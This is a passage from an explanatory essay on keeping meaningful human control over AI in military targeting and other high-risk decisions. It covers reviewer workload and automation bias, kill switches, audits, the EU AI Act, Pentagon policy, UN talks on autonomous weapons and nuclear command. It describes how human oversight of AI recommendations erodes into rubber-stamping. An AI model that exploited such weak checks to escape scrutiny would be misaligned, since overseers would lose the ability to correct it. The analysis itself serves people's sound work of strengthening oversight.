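Now the software is upgraded, and the volume doubles to 100 irreversible recommendations and 1,900 others. Proper checking would take 780 hours. The organisation could hire 48 more reviewers, or cap the volume at about 1,025 recommendations a day. Otherwise, it has to cut scrutiny in one of these ways:

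| What the organisation protects | Time for each irreversible action | Time for each other action |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions | 4 hours | None |
| Other actions | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Neither | About 2 hours | About 6 minutes |

Protecting the routine cases reduces the check on an irreversible action from four hours to twelve minutes.

Reviewers will probably end up scrutinising each recommendation less, because that requires no decision. Hiring more reviewers requires someone to approve the budget, and training them takes months. Capping the number of recommendations means turning down some that may be good, and the people who wanted them will complain. If nobody does either, 380 hours of unfinished work pile up every day, and reviewers start to work faster. A reviewer who still takes four hours looks slow next to colleagues who take two, and any errors those colleagues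 miss may appear months later or never.

A rule can prevent this by setting a minimum check for irreversible actions and making unchecked recommendations lapse. After the upgrade, the 100 irreversible recommendations would take up all 400 hours, and the other 1,900 would wait. Managers would notice the backlog at once and would have to choose between hiring people, accepting fewer recommendations and openly reducing the routine checks, instead of leaving that hard choice to tired reviewers.

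A rule that only sets a minimum review time is easy to evade, because a reviewer can leave a file open for four hours while she does something else. The rule should also specify what she has to check.

### Checking against an independent source

A rule could require planners to check each building on a target list against a current public map and an image less than a month old. In the Minab case, the planners had enough people for such a check, but no rule required it. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, calls for compulsory human verification before lethal actions, particularly those likely to kill civilians. That would help only if the person checks the target against a source other than the record the recommendation was based on.

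Pentagon guidance that took effect in September 2026 requires developers to treat code written by AI as unverified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The code must pass much the same reviews and security tests as code written by people, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security. Tests provide independent evidence, because running a program can reveal a fault that both the AI and the reviewer overlooked.

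Making a check compulsory doesn't guarantee that people do it properly. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when hospitals in eight cities introduced a checklist, which included confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation. David Urbach and colleagues later studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had pushed all hospitals to adopt such checklists. Deaths there fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. The first study may have overstated the benefit because it had no control group, or staff in Ontario may have ticked the boxes without making the checks.

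Pressure for speed can also reduce the number of independent checks. In September 2026, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster approval of anti-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, one military service must not repeat another's safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This avoids wasted work if the first review was sound, but if that review missed a fault, every service that relies on it will miss the fault too.

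### Power to stop and later audit

People also need a way to stop a process that goes wrong. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes when faulty software sent millions of unintended orders to the market. Regulators found that the system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody had acted on them. Staff then looked for the fault while the software kept trading, and one attempted repair made things worse.

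The firm was losing about $10 million a minute, so it needed someone who could switch the system off before looking for the cause. A rule that allows this works where stopping is safe. An air-defence battery that shuts down during an attack leaves the base exposed, so its designers have to decide beforehand what it should do instead.

The power to stop also depends on what happens to people who use it. Hegseth's memo tells commanders to count delay as a risk alongside the risk of using the weapons. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. The memo doesn't change the rules for firing the weapons. Written explanations can expose careless refusals, but if approvals don't need them, a busy official will find it easier to approve a request than to reject it.

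An audit comes too late to change the decision, but it can reveal how people made it. After an American strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, investigators reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. War on the Rocks warns that militaries can't learn this way when nobody can trace how an AI nominated a target. The Pentagon's software guidance deals with part of the problem by requiring teams to record the models, versions and main datasets they used.

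An auditor checking whether people still judge for themselves would also need to know how much time reviewers spent, which sources they opened and how often they refused approval. The auditor can repeat a random sample of reviews instead of all of them. If 3% of approvals contain an error, a random sample of 100 approvals has about a 95% chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.97^100). Mackiewicz proposes independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure, and random sampling would add cases in which nobody has noticed a failure yet.

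### European law

The European Union's AI Act, the most detailed law on human oversight of AI, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or public benefits. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that an overseer can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. For software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

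These articles require more than a person's presence. An organisation could hardly claim that a reviewer effectively oversees a system if she has 1.2 seconds per case. But neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload, so courts and regulators will have to decide how much time is enough.

The EU AI Act's duties for most high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

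### American military rules

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The American government has explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and doesn't require a person to control each shot. A person can instead exercise judgement by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon.

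The directive therefore allows the preset limits used in air defence. It also requires a weapon to finish its attack within the period and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. These limits on the machine are useful, but they don't guarantee the commander any particular amount of time to set them.

The directive covers weapons, so it probably doesn't apply to decision-support software like Maven. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) says people don't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

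Recent American policy has mostly aimed at speed. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for the newest commercial models to reach its users within 30 days of public release, and it set up a board that can waive internal requirements that slow adoption. The strategy's main argument is that moving too slowly is riskier than deploying imperfect AI. In June, the president told the military and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

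The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, people start actions today, but the new doctrine anticipates systems in which AI starts them and people monitor. The doctrine also says that the speed of future war may require fully autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal problems and the need for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply those guidelines. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

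Both statements can be true, since the doctrine describes a possible future and the official described the present. But a human was also in the loop for the strike on Minab. The official's assurance covers who decides, and the strategy's deadlines are for adopting AI. Neither sets a minimum time for each review or a minimum number of reviewers for each command.

### The declaration and the UN talks

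The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. It isn't legally binding. Kahn and colleagues quote a provision that people who use or approve military AI should have enough training to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Their survey of cadets gives some evidence that training helps. But an officer with 20 seconds per target has no time to apply that training.

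Countries have also discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026, nearly 130 of them agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The next month, a committee of the UN General Assembly called for treaty negotiations, with 163 states in support (Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

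A conference in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November without a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts now has two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Around 100 countries had supported regulation, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among its opponents (Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026)).

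Even a binding treaty might not give reviewers enough time to exercise judgement. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes the weapons under discussion as those that select and attack targets without human intervention. If software selects the target and an officer approves it after 20 seconds, the system may fall outside that definition. A government could therefore comply by adding a person who quickly approves each target. However, the experts' provisional text of May 2025, also quoted by Kahn and colleagues, called for measures against automation bias, and the next two years of talks could make these more exact.

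### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments find it easier to agree on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use them. Section 1638 of the American defence act for 2025 states that AI must not compromise the principle of keeping a human in the loop. In September 2026, two members of Congress asked President Trump to get the same commitment from Xi, according to National Herald's *US lawmakers want Trump to seek China’s pledge on human control*.

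According to the American account of their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the more general Chinese account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, and they still have to decide what counts as a major action (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have readily disavowed AI launch decisions but have made no formal commitment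 to renounce them.

All these statements require a human to take part, but none requires that the human have enough time to decide. A president who has four minutes to act on a briefing written by software would satisfy them. The Chinese scholar Tianjiao Jiang raised a related problem in proposals he published with the American researcher Melanie Sisson in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, he wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that China and the United States can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Such a definition could include a minimum time for deciding and an independent source for every warning.

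### If the rival has no such rules

The main objection to all these rules is that a rival without them will act first. The Cipher Brief argues that AI can reduce the time for observing and interpreting to almost nothing, but can't shorten human deliberation. If one side lets machines handle the whole process and the other leaves the decision to a person, their speeds differ by orders of magnitude. Hegseth similarly complained, when he announced a new command for autonomous warfare in September 2026, that war was changing faster than the process to support it (The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*).

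The objection is strongest where seconds matter, as in missile defence and some cyberattacks. In those cases, preset limits or later review can replace approval of each action. The objection is much weaker for buildings, because they don't move. A four-hour check delays the first strike by four hours, but it needn't reduce the number of strikes per day, because reviewers can work in parallel. Checking 1,000 targets a day for four hours each would take 500 people working eight-hour shifts. Trained analysts are scarce, but a military with over a million people in uniform could train that many.

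The hardest cases are both urgent and irreversible. A War on the Rocks article describes a hypothetical commander who is responsible for many deaths, is in secret ceasefire talks, and is about to leave for an unknown place. A strike would be lawful but would almost certainly end the talks. A rival that didn't care about the talks would decide faster, and no rule can give the officer deciding whether to strike more time before the commander leaves.

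The commentary proposes redesigning oversight. Militaries could use AI to find relevant precedents, warn of objections from allies and argue against each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. This could help an officer make better use of a few minutes, if the program that raises objections draws on different information from the one that makes recommendations. But she would also have to read the objections, and the commentary acknowledges that questioning a machine can use up the time it saves. The commentary also warns that software can determine which options a commander sees.

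War on the Rocks also argues that restraint gives democracies an advantage, because it holds alliances together and keeps voters' support for a war. That is plausible, but the commentary offers no measurements, and the benefit would come slowly, while the harm from a lost battle is immediate. Careful checks also have a more direct military benefit, because a missile that hits a school by mistake has not destroyed its intended target. A faster army therefore gains less than its number of strikes suggests.

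Rivals could also agree to keep the same checks, which would remove the disadvantage. Perry World House thinks AI's rapid progress is less of an obstacle to such agreements than people assume, because militaries take years to absorb new technology. Verification is harder, because satellites can't show how long an officer looked at a file. Each government would have to open some of its records to the other or trust that the checks took place.
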